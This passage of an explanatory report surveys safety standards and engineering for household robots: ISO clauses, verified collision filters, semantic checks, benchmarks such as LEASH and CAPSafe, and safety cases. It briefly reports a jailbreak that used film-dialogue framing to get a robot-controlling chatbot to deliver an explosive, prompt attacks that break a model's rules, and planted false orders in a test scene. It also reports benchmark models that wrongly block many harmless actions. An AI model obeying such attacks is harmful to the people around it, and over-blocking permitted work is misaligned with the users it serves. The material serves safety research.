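| Start-up and restart; people unaware of the robot; navigation errors | 5.4, 5.14, 5.16 | Often lead to it | Accuracy of navigation |
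| Electromagnetic interference; insufficient durability; environmental conditions | 5.8, 5.11, 5.15 | Can lead to it through faults | Endurance; protection against dust and water |
| Battery charging; energy storage and supply; electrostatic potential | 5.2, 5.3, 5.5 | None needed | Electrical safety of the charger and the robot |
| Emissions, including noise, substances, extreme temperatures and radiation | 5.7 | None needed | Noise level; laser and lamp class |
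| Stress, posture and usage | 5.9 | None needed | Fit to body dimensions |
| Incorrect autonomous decisions and actions | 5.12 | None needed | Reliability of decisions |

The standard therefore covers much more than collisions, but most of the non-contact hazards start in the robot itself, for example in its battery, motors or lamps. Only the last group plainly includes what the robot decides to do with other objects.

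Some standards also explain how to measure a hazard without setting a limit on it. The noise standards cover how to measure and declare noise, whereas the crushing standard sets minimum gaps for parts of the body. ISO warned in 2014 that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed for collisions, so manufacturers had to justify their own figures even for this, the best-known hazard.

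The standards leave the manufacturer the most freedom in handling hazards from autonomous decisions. According to BSI, the standard requires the manufacturer to make wrong decisions less likely and to limit the injuries they cause. In BSI's examples, a robot that carries people checks that its passenger is correctly seated before it sets off, and stops only where the passenger can safely get off. The collection of test methods includes one for checking how reliable such decisions are, but ISO lets the manufacturer choose the tests and their parameters based on its own risk assessment.

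Such testing can work for a single well-defined decision. A tester needs about 3,000 varied trials without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that a robot wrongly judges a passenger to be seated in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. A household robot makes many kinds of decision, and each needs its own trials and its own definition of a correct result. *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the example of washing a cup, which needs its own criterion for cleanliness.

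### A blanket, an allergen and a tool on the stairs

The three cases below show how much the standard covers. The clause given for each is inferred from the standard's headings and definitions, and an official assessor might decide differently.

If a robot leaves a blanket on a space heater, the clause on incorrect autonomous decisions best fits the hazard. The clause on emissions doesn't fit, because the heat comes from the heater and not from the robot. The clause on environmental conditions mainly concerns how the surroundings affect the robot, such as through water or dust. ISO's risk assessment rules also require manufacturers to consider wrong decisions and uncertainty about the objects that a servant robot handles. A manufacturer that follows these rules carefully should find this hazard.

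A conforming robot could still start the fire. The manufacturer may have overlooked the combination of blanket and heater, or it may have included a heater detector that sometimes misses and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The standard's concept of a safe state wouldn't prevent the fire either. ISO defines a safe state as a condition of the robot in which it presents no impending hazard. On a narrow reading, a robot that has dropped the blanket and parked in the hall is in a safe state while the blanket begins to smoulder.

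**A robot serves peanuts to an allergic guest.** The clause on emissions covers substances, but its heading suggests only those the robot gives off, such as leaking fluids. The closest match is again the hazard of incorrect decisions. The risk assessment must also consider differences in the knowledge and physical condition of users and other exposed people, which would include allergies.

Since the robot can't detect the allergy, the manufacturer could make it ask before serving food, or state in the manual that residents must enter all allergies. If the manufacturer chose the manual and could justify the remaining risk, the robot would conform to the standard and could still serve the peanuts to a visitor whose allergy nobody had entered. Whether the decision was incorrect is also debatable, since the robot delivered exactly what the host had ordered.

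**A robot leaves a screwdriver on a stair.** The clause on people's lack of awareness of robots would apply if somebody tripped over the robot itself on the stair, but it doesn't mention objects the robot has left behind. The standard defines a "safety-related obstacle" as something that can cause harm if it comes into contact with the robot. The screwdriver would meet that definition if the robot might trip over it, but not merely because a resident might.

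Incorrect decisions are therefore the closest match here too. A ban on releasing objects on stairs would prevent this case, but the standard's headings don't include one, so it will be added only if someone thinks of it during the risk assessment.

### What will the revision change?

ISO has been revising the standard for several years, and national standards bodies voted on a draft between August and November 2024. The revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has been registered as a final draft since July 2025. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue showed it in the approval phase and listed the 2014 edition, which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2020, as current. A web search that month found no published edition of the revision. The details below come from the 2024 draft and could differ in the final text.

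The draft extends the scope from personal care robots to service robots, including those for professional use, but drops robots that carry people. It explicitly applies to robots with several intended uses if at least one is within its scope. It also adds clauses on cybersecurity, data privacy and the use of lifts.

The 2014 edition mainly covers harm to people but includes domestic animals and property "where appropriate". The draft's scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and no longer mentions animals or property. The draft would still cover a fire, an allergic reaction and a fall on the stairs, but the case for covering coffee spilled into a laptop would be weaker than before.

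The requirements for functional safety become more detailed. Functional safety concerns whether protective functions, such as an emergency stop, work when needed. The draft has a mandatory annex on how reliable each function must be. The required level depends on how severe the injury could be, how probable it is and whether the person could avoid it. On one of the scales it uses, which runs from a to e, level d requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in a million per hour. If a robot runs for 2,000 hours a year, a stop function at this level would fail dangerously less than once in 500 years on average.

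This precision doesn't extend to the three cases. Nothing triggers the stop function when the robot lets go of the blanket, even if the function works perfectly. The draft keeps a clause on autonomous decisions, with subsections on design, safeguards, instructions and verification like those for other hazards. A manufacturer could use this clause to justify a function that prevents the robot from releasing fabric near a heater. The manufacturer would then have to show that the robot recognises heaters reliably, but a camera system with no hardware or software faults can still mistake a heater for a shelf.

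### Factories, cars and the law

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, excludes some of these hazards. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), doesn't apply to household or service robots. It also excludes uses with hygienic requirements and the handling of dangerous loads such as molten metal or acids. The knife that has cut raw chicken and the bucket of bleach would probably fall under these exclusions even if the robot worked in a factory. A working draft of common requirements for industrial and service robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, also leaves out hygiene and dangerous loads.

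The new edition of ISO 10218 states its functional safety requirements more explicitly, adds cybersecurity and incorporates the rules for robots that work next to people (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). None of these main changes concerns what happens to an object after the robot puts it down.

This matters less in factories because ISO treats the robot alone as an incomplete machine and assigns hazards from a particular application, such as welding, to the second part of the standard. The company that installs the robot knows what it will weld, so it can assess that task and put up a fence. Nobody performs this assessment when a resident gives a household robot a new task in one sentence.

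ISO 21448 comes closer to addressing the problem of the unrecognised heater. It covers hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken, for example when a camera misreads a scene. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They redesign the vehicle to handle the known hazardous scenarios and test it to find unknown ones. The standard's forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, but not deliberate alteration of the system.

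The same method would suit the blanket case, since the robot's motors and software can all work as designed. But unknown scenarios would be harder to find than they are for cars, because a household robot may fold laundry in the morning and cook in the evening, while a car always drives on roads, even if traffic varies.

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the current Machinery Directive in January 2027. ISO standards are not law, but a product that conforms to a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. ISO's 2024 draft has an annex relating its clauses to the regulation's. If the EU cites the finished standard, the quality of its clause on autonomous decisions will affect how manufacturers demonstrate compliance.

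### Does a risk assessment already cover everything?

A defender of the standards can argue that they need no new clause for blankets. ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, without mentioning contact, and says its list of hazards should not be considered complete. Manufacturers must look for further hazards from the robot's design, its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer can foresee that someone will ask a household robot to put away a blanket in a room with a heater. If it never considered this, the fault would lie in its assessment rather than in the standard.

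This is a fair reading, and it gives an injured person grounds to ask why the manufacturer overlooked the hazard. But it assumes that the manufacturer can survey the foreseeable uses. Suppose a robot handles 200 kinds of object and can put them in 50 kinds of place. An engineer who spends five minutes on each of the 10,000 combinations would finish in about five months, which a manufacturer can afford. The survey would find both the blanket on the heater and the screwdriver on the stair.

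The list becomes unmanageable when it must also cover circumstances. Adding ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the heater is on or a guest has an allergy, multiplies the work by 1,024, to more than 400 years. Engineers can shorten the list considerably by assessing properties such as "flammable" and "hot" instead of objects, as SafeManip does, but a robot that accepts any spoken request can still receive a task that no one considered.

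A manufacturer can also restrict the intended use. A robot sold only to fold laundry on a table needs a much shorter risk assessment than one sold to help around the house. Experience with care robots in Japan suggests that narrow tasks make precise requirements possible. *ロボット介護機器開発等推進事業 事後評価報告書*, a project report from Japan's medical research agency AMED, says that inexperienced developers struggle to derive safety measures from a separate risk assessment for each product. The project therefore developed quantitative criteria and test methods for three groups of devices, which help carers lift people or help people move around outdoors. The devices in each group have the same functions, so one set of tests can cover the whole group.

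General-purpose robots don't yet have comparable criteria. In July 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute published *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド*, a guide to evaluating robots that use AI. It argues that these robots need an additional evaluation because functional safety has mainly addressed physical harm. The guide draws on experiments with robots that serve food in restaurants and robots that deliver parcels under remote supervision. It leaves vision-language-action models, the policies most likely to receive open-ended household tasks, to later editions. It also tells companies to assess the risks of each use themselves.

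Someone could repeat the assessment whenever the robot's work changes. Nakabo (2019), in *生活支援ロボットの安全マネジメント規格*, argues that making a robot safe as a machine under ISO 13482 is not enough, because safety also depends on how people operate and manage it. He presents JIS Y 1001, a Japanese standard for managing the safety of robot services. A hospital or restaurant can put an employee in charge of safety management and have new tasks approved before the robot starts them, but a family is unlikely to do the same before asking its robot to tidy the living room.

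## How can a filter simple enough to verify be combined with checks that cover more hazards?

A manufacturer that has listed its robot's hazards still has to show that something prevents each of them. It can prove this for collisions, because a filter that works with a few distances and speeds is simple enough for engineers to analyse completely. To keep blankets off heaters, the robot needs a neural network that recognises both, and nobody knows how to prove that the network will recognise every heater.

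Part of the difference is the number of possible inputs. A computer that runs a million tests a second can test every possible input to a monitor with 20 yes-or-no signals in about a second. With 60 signals, it would need more than 36,000 years. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 10,000 such signals. A proof can cover infinitely many distances without testing each one, but it requires equations, and there is no equation for what counts as a heater.

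Designers can prove properties of a filter with few variables, test it exhaustively and have it certified, but it covers few hazards. Semantic checks cover many more, although designers can prove little about them.

### Keeping the trusted part small

Runtime assurance is a way to use a complex controller without having to prove anything about it. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

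- an untrusted controller, which does the work and may be arbitrarily complex
- a trusted monitor, which checks whether the system would still be recoverable after the next command
- a trusted fallback controller, which takes over if it would not

"Untrusted" means only that the safety argument doesn't rely on the controller. A predictive filter with a verified braking plan has this structure, and the robot's policy is the untrusted controller.

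The safety argument relies on the monitor, the fallback, the switch between controllers, the sensors they read and the computer they run on. An error in any of these can invalidate the proof, so engineers keep them few and simple. Putting a vision-language model inside the monitor would make the argument depend on billions of learned parameters. Keeping the model outside lets the manufacturer replace it without redoing the proof.

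In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) put a geometric safety layer under π0, a general-purpose robot policy. The layer prevented every collision on a Franka arm that picked up fruit and balls. Without it, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With the layer, the success rate rose on the easiest task and fell on the two harder ones, and successful runs took 25 seconds on average instead of 23.

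The layer worked without retraining the policy. Its proof assumes that the layer has access to the robot's state and a formula for every constraint. In the trials, the researchers drew the boxes around the obstacles themselves.

A designer can add a semantic check to a verified filter without weakening the filter's proof, provided that the check can only forbid commands. The robot may then carry out only commands that both the filter and the check permit, so no mistake in the check can let through a command that the filter forbids. If at some moment no command passes both, the verified fallback takes over.

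The verified filter must also come last, just before the motors. If the semantic check could change a command afterwards, it might steer the arm into a wall to keep a cup away from a laptop.

A drawback of this rule is that the semantic check can't allow exceptions, so the arm can't push a cushion aside even if the check identifies it correctly. Allowing the exception would make the collision proof depend on recognising cushions.

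The fallback is a further weakness, because braking ends most collision hazards but not most semantic ones.

### How many hazards get past both layers?

Suppose a household robot would cause 100 accidents if nothing prevented them. Forty are geometric, such as an elbow hitting a shelf, and the verified filter blocks them all. The other 60 depend on what objects are or on what happens later. A semantic check catches 80 percent of these, or 48, so 12 accidents remain. Raising its catch rate to 90 percent would cut the remainder to 6. A better collision proof wouldn't reduce it, because the filter already blocks every geometric accident.

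More hazards get through when both layers fail together. Suppose a faulty camera makes the filter miss 4 of the 40 geometric hazards. If the semantic check has its own camera and also catches 80 percent of these 4, an average of 0.8 get through, for a total of 12.8. If both layers use the faulty camera, all 4 may get through, for a total of 16.

Hazards that both the planner and the semantic check miss can matter more. Suppose the check recognises 48 of the 60 non-geometric hazards, and the planner avoids 45 by itself, which leaves 15 for the check. If the check's errors are independent of the planner's, it catches 12 of the 15 and 3 remain. But if the 48 include all 45 that the planner already avoids, the check catches only 3 of the 15 and 12 remain. A test of the check alone would show it recognising 80 percent of the hazards in both cases.

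Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that even models from different companies can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, so one may fail to notice the other's mistakes. They call for ways to measure how often two models fail on the same cases.

### How well do semantic checks recognise hazards?

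A semantic check can miss a hazard or block a harmless action, so a useful test has to measure both kinds of error. ASIMOV, a 2025 benchmark that Sinha and colleagues cite, tests models with questions and answers. Such tests are cheap and endanger nobody, but a model that answers correctly may still plan badly. Later benchmarks therefore also test plans and actions.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev et al., 2026) tests both with written descriptions of household scenes. In the first part, a model judges 1,000 single actions, half of them hazardous. The researchers made scenes safe or unsafe by changing the properties of objects. For example, turning on a microwave is hazardous if the bowl inside contains a metal spoon. In the second part, the model plans 243 household tasks in scenes that average 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. Every task has at least one safe plan.

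The table gives results for five of the nine models. The last column uses the best of five prompting methods for each model.

| Model | Hazardous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8% | 22.7% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.6% | 16.0% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6% | 21.4% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.2% | 6.6% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 10.4% | 44.9% |

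Gemini 3 Pro missed almost no hazards but blocked more than a fifth of the harmless actions. If one in 1,000 of a robot's actions were hazardous, a check with these error rates would block more than 220 harmless actions for every hazard it caught. The number in practice should be lower, because the harmless actions in the benchmark closely resemble hazardous ones and most household actions don't.

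Recognising a single hazard was also much easier than planning around a dozen. Qwen3-32B had the highest overall accuracy on single actions but completed fewer than a third of the tasks safely. In 62 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe plans, the only problem was a hazard left behind at the end, such as a stove still on. A collision filter also misses delayed harms like these.

The models received accurate descriptions of every object, so the results don't include errors in vision. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

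*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds vision and lets hazards appear during the task. For example, a robot may discover that a plate is dirty only after opening the cabinet it is in. The benchmark has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 risks and checks whether the robot takes each precaution at the right time. A robot that wipes the plate after putting an apple on it commits a violation, even though the plate ends up clean.

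The models in this test, such as GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.5 series, are now old. They completed fewer than 40 percent of tasks safely. Prompting them to identify risks before planning improved safety by an average of 9.3 percent but lowered task success by 9.4 percent. Lu and colleagues attribute most failures to the models not identifying the risk.

### LEASH: checking the task, each action and each release

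*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested current models that control a robot arm directly. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. The robot should refuse some instructions, such as putting a phone into a bowl of water. It can carry out others safely or unsafely, for example by moving a cup around a laptop or over it. In the remaining tasks, a cat jumps into the basket the robot is about to fill, a note in the scene contains false orders, or the robot has to remember an allergy from an earlier request.

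LEASH adds three gates to the planner:

- The task gate reviews the instruction and the camera images before planning starts. It can end the task.
- The action gate reviews each action before the arm carries it out.
- The commit gate pauses a long action just before the gripper opens or the robot pours, and reviews that step with new images.

When the action gate or the commit gate rejects a step, the planner must propose another step or stop. The gates use Jev, a fast model that returns a safety score instead of text. The planner and the gates receive the same 13 safety rules.

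The table shows the share of runs that human reviewers judged harmful, including near misses such as carrying a knife over a hand. A dash means the researchers did not test that combination.

| Planner | Simulation, without LEASH | Simulation, with LEASH | Real arm, without LEASH | Real arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
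| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Harm fell for every planner, and the overall share of runs that were both safe and successful rose. A gate takes 1.5 to 2 seconds per review, which added relatively little time because the planners were already slow. The average simulated run with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol grew from 245 to 249 seconds.

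The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the gates, because the planners without LEASH also lacked the 13 rules. Zhu and colleagues did not test the gates and the rules separately because that would have required thousands of additional runs. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about 52 percent of the unsafe instructions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the harmful instructions that the gate let through, and the paper concludes that the planner provides most of the safety.

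On the real arm, the task gate was even less useful. The 13 tasks contain 15 instructions, 5 of them unsafe. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the planner, the gate judged 10 of the 15 correctly, which is what it would have scored by approving every instruction.

The figures for the other two gates look much better, but they measure something else, the share of approved steps that were safe. With GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, that share was more than 99.9 percent. A gate that approves everything would also reach 99.9 percent if the planner proposed 999 safe steps for every unsafe one. Zhu and colleagues could not calculate the gates' miss rate (the share of unsafe proposals they approve) or false-alarm rate (the share of safe proposals they reject), because rejected steps never ran and so were never labeled safe or unsafe.

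Another comparison suggests that Jev rejected many safe plans. When the researchers replaced Jev with GPT-6 Luna as the reviewer and kept the same planner and rules, GPT-6 Astra safely completed 87 percent of the tasks with an avoidable hazard, up from 60 percent. No harm occurred with either reviewer. However, GPT-6 Luna takes about 12 seconds per review, which the researchers consider too slow.

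The 13 rules also match the test unusually closely. They forbid carrying open drinks over objects that must stay dry, and they mention allergies, medication limits, hot tools and objects dangerous for infants, all of which appear in the tasks. The results therefore show how well LEASH handles hazards that someone has already named.

Thirteen runs without harm are also compatible with a true harm rate of about 20 percent. The 276 simulated runs per planner give a tighter limit on that rate, but they consist of 92 tasks run three times each, and those tasks are variations on 19 basic scenes.

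The real arm avoided some harm because the planners refused to work near people. With LEASH, the four planners that caused no harm completed the same 11 tasks and failed the same two: moving a cleaver around a mannequin's hand and placing a knife near one. When the researchers replaced the hand with a phone or a power strip, the planners started work at once.

### Should safety be inside the model or around it?

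One position is that developers should train safety into the model that plans the robot's actions. Training can shift a model's behaviour towards what users want. The planner is also the only component that can find a safe way to do the job, because a gate can reject the route over the laptop but can't propose a detour. The LEASH results support this argument, since capable planners with written rules caught many of the hazards that the gates missed.

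Kim and colleagues reply that nothing stops the robot when the model is wrong. A well-trained model can still encounter a situation unlike its training data, and an attacker can use prompts to make it break its rules. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes how researchers, by presenting their instructions as film dialogue, got a chatbot that controlled a robot to deliver an explosive device.

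Kim and colleagues propose guardrails that the model can't bypass. A decision gate checks the meaning of every plan, and an action gate enforces physical limits on every motor command. The guardrails should share no parameters or training objectives with the planner, and as little training data as possible. Engineers could then test and update each part separately.

LEASH follows this design only in part. Its gates use a different model from the planner, but both are given the same rules, so the planner and all the gates may miss a hazard that the rules omit. Giving the gates a separately written set of rules would reduce this risk, but the planner could then repeatedly propose actions that the gates reject under rules it doesn't have.

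Kim and colleagues argue that modular guardrails are necessary, and they support this with examples, not experiments. Their case against relying on today's models alone is convincing, but it doesn't rule out a future method that handles physical and semantic hazards together. Sinha and colleagues leave that question open because there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of hazard. Latent filters are already a small example, since the same method has prevented both toppled blocks and spilled sweets.

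Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment* for layers that take context into account. According to Penn Engineering, they recommend explicit written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages and training data that includes information about safety. This combines training with external checks, for the usual reason that a single failure is less likely to defeat a layered system. But as the numerical example shows, a second layer helps only when it doesn't fail in the same cases as the first.

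Combining layers can also create hazards. Sinha and colleagues warn that mismatches in representation or timing between a high-level planner and a low-level controller can produce unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. Suppose a semantic check approves a route that carries coffee around a laptop. A person then steps in front of the arm, and the collision filter moves the cup sideways, over the keyboard. Both layers worked as intended, but the semantic check never reviewed the new path.

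The semantic layer can translate its judgement into a constraint that the lower filter can enforce. Semantic filters do this when they treat the space above a laptop as an obstacle for a full cup. Kim and colleagues imagine a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot stuck holding the pan. The semantic layer could instead enlarge the zone around the child from 0.3 metres to 1 metre. The action gate would then slow the robot and guide it to put the pan down farther away.

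### Deriving the constraints from the losses

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, starts her analysis from the losses people want to prevent instead of from the mechanisms available. She argues that many accidents in complex systems happen when working parts interact badly, so verifying each part separately isn't enough. For example, after NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, investigators concluded that the software had most likely registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines too early, although no part had broken.

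Her method is called STPA, for system-theoretic process analysis. Applied to a household robot that cooks, it could proceed as follows:

1. The analysts list the losses, such as an injured resident or a burnt kitchen.
2. They identify conditions of the whole system that can lead to a loss, such as a stove that is on with nobody able to turn it off. Each condition yields a constraint, here that a lit stove must always have someone or something ready to turn it off.
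3. They draw the control structure, which shows who can command what and what feedback they receive. It includes the resident, the planner, the filter, the motors and the stove.
4. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to omit it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
5. They look for reasons why this could happen. The resident might cancel the cooking task, for example, and the planner might then delete "turn off the stove" from its list.

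Engineers can assign each of the resulting constraints to the part that can best enforce it. A remote switch could turn off the stove, a temporal-logic monitor could keep the robot in the kitchen, and the planner could keep the task on its list after a cancellation. By asking about commands given at the wrong moment, the analysts could also find the coffee problem, because they would consider when a sideways correction is dangerous.

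A home has only a few kinds of loss, so starting STPA from those losses produces a much shorter list than going through every combination of object and place. But like a risk assessment under ISO's standards, STPA depends on the analysts' imagination, because they must think of the causes in the last step, and nothing proves that their list is complete. STPA also doesn't estimate how often an accident will happen, so the manufacturer still needs tests.

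### What may each layer claim in a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Sinha and colleagues expect safety cases for general-purpose robots to rely heavily on evaluation. Testing with real hazards is dangerous, so much of the evidence has to come from simulation and question-answering tests, and a smaller number of real trials has to show that those results hold in the real world. They also want testing to continue after the robot goes on sale, and failures to be ranked by severity.

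The table shows a claim that each layer could support.

| Layer | Claim | Main evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified collision filter | The arm stays clear of mapped obstacles if sensor errors and obstacle speeds stay within stated limits | Proof, plus tests of those limits | An obstacle missing from the map |
| Temporal-logic monitor | The robot never takes a forbidden step if the propositions are true | Proof, plus tests of the sensors that supply the propositions | A dirty knife recorded as clean |
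| Semantic check | In scenes like those tested, the check misses and wrongly blocks no more than stated shares of actions | Tests on representative scenes | New kinds of object, or a planner with the same blind spots |
| Trained planner | The planner proposes fewer hazardous actions than before training | Comparative tests | An unfamiliar request or a successful attack |
| Whole robot | The remaining risk is acceptable for the stated tasks | Hazard analysis, tests of all layers together and records from use | Tasks that nobody considered |

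The safety claim for the collision filter holds whichever planner sends the commands, but the claim for a system of semantic gates depends on the planner. In simulation, with the same gates and rules, LEASH left no harmful runs with GPT-6 Astra, but 12.7 percent of runs were harmful with GPT-6 Luna. A manufacturer therefore has to repeat the tests whenever it replaces the planner or its supplier updates it.

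Repeating them in simulation is practical. Supporting a harm rate below one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 runs without harm, which would take just under nine days on one simulator at roughly four minutes each. It is harder to make sure that the simulated tasks resemble what residents will ask for.

A claim about one layer also can't replace a claim about another. In the example with 100 accidents, the proof covers only the 40 geometric ones. A manufacturer can truthfully write that the arm won't hit mapped obstacles under stated conditions. If it shortens this to "provably safe", a resident could reasonably believe that the proof covers fires too, and go out while the robot has a pan on the stove.
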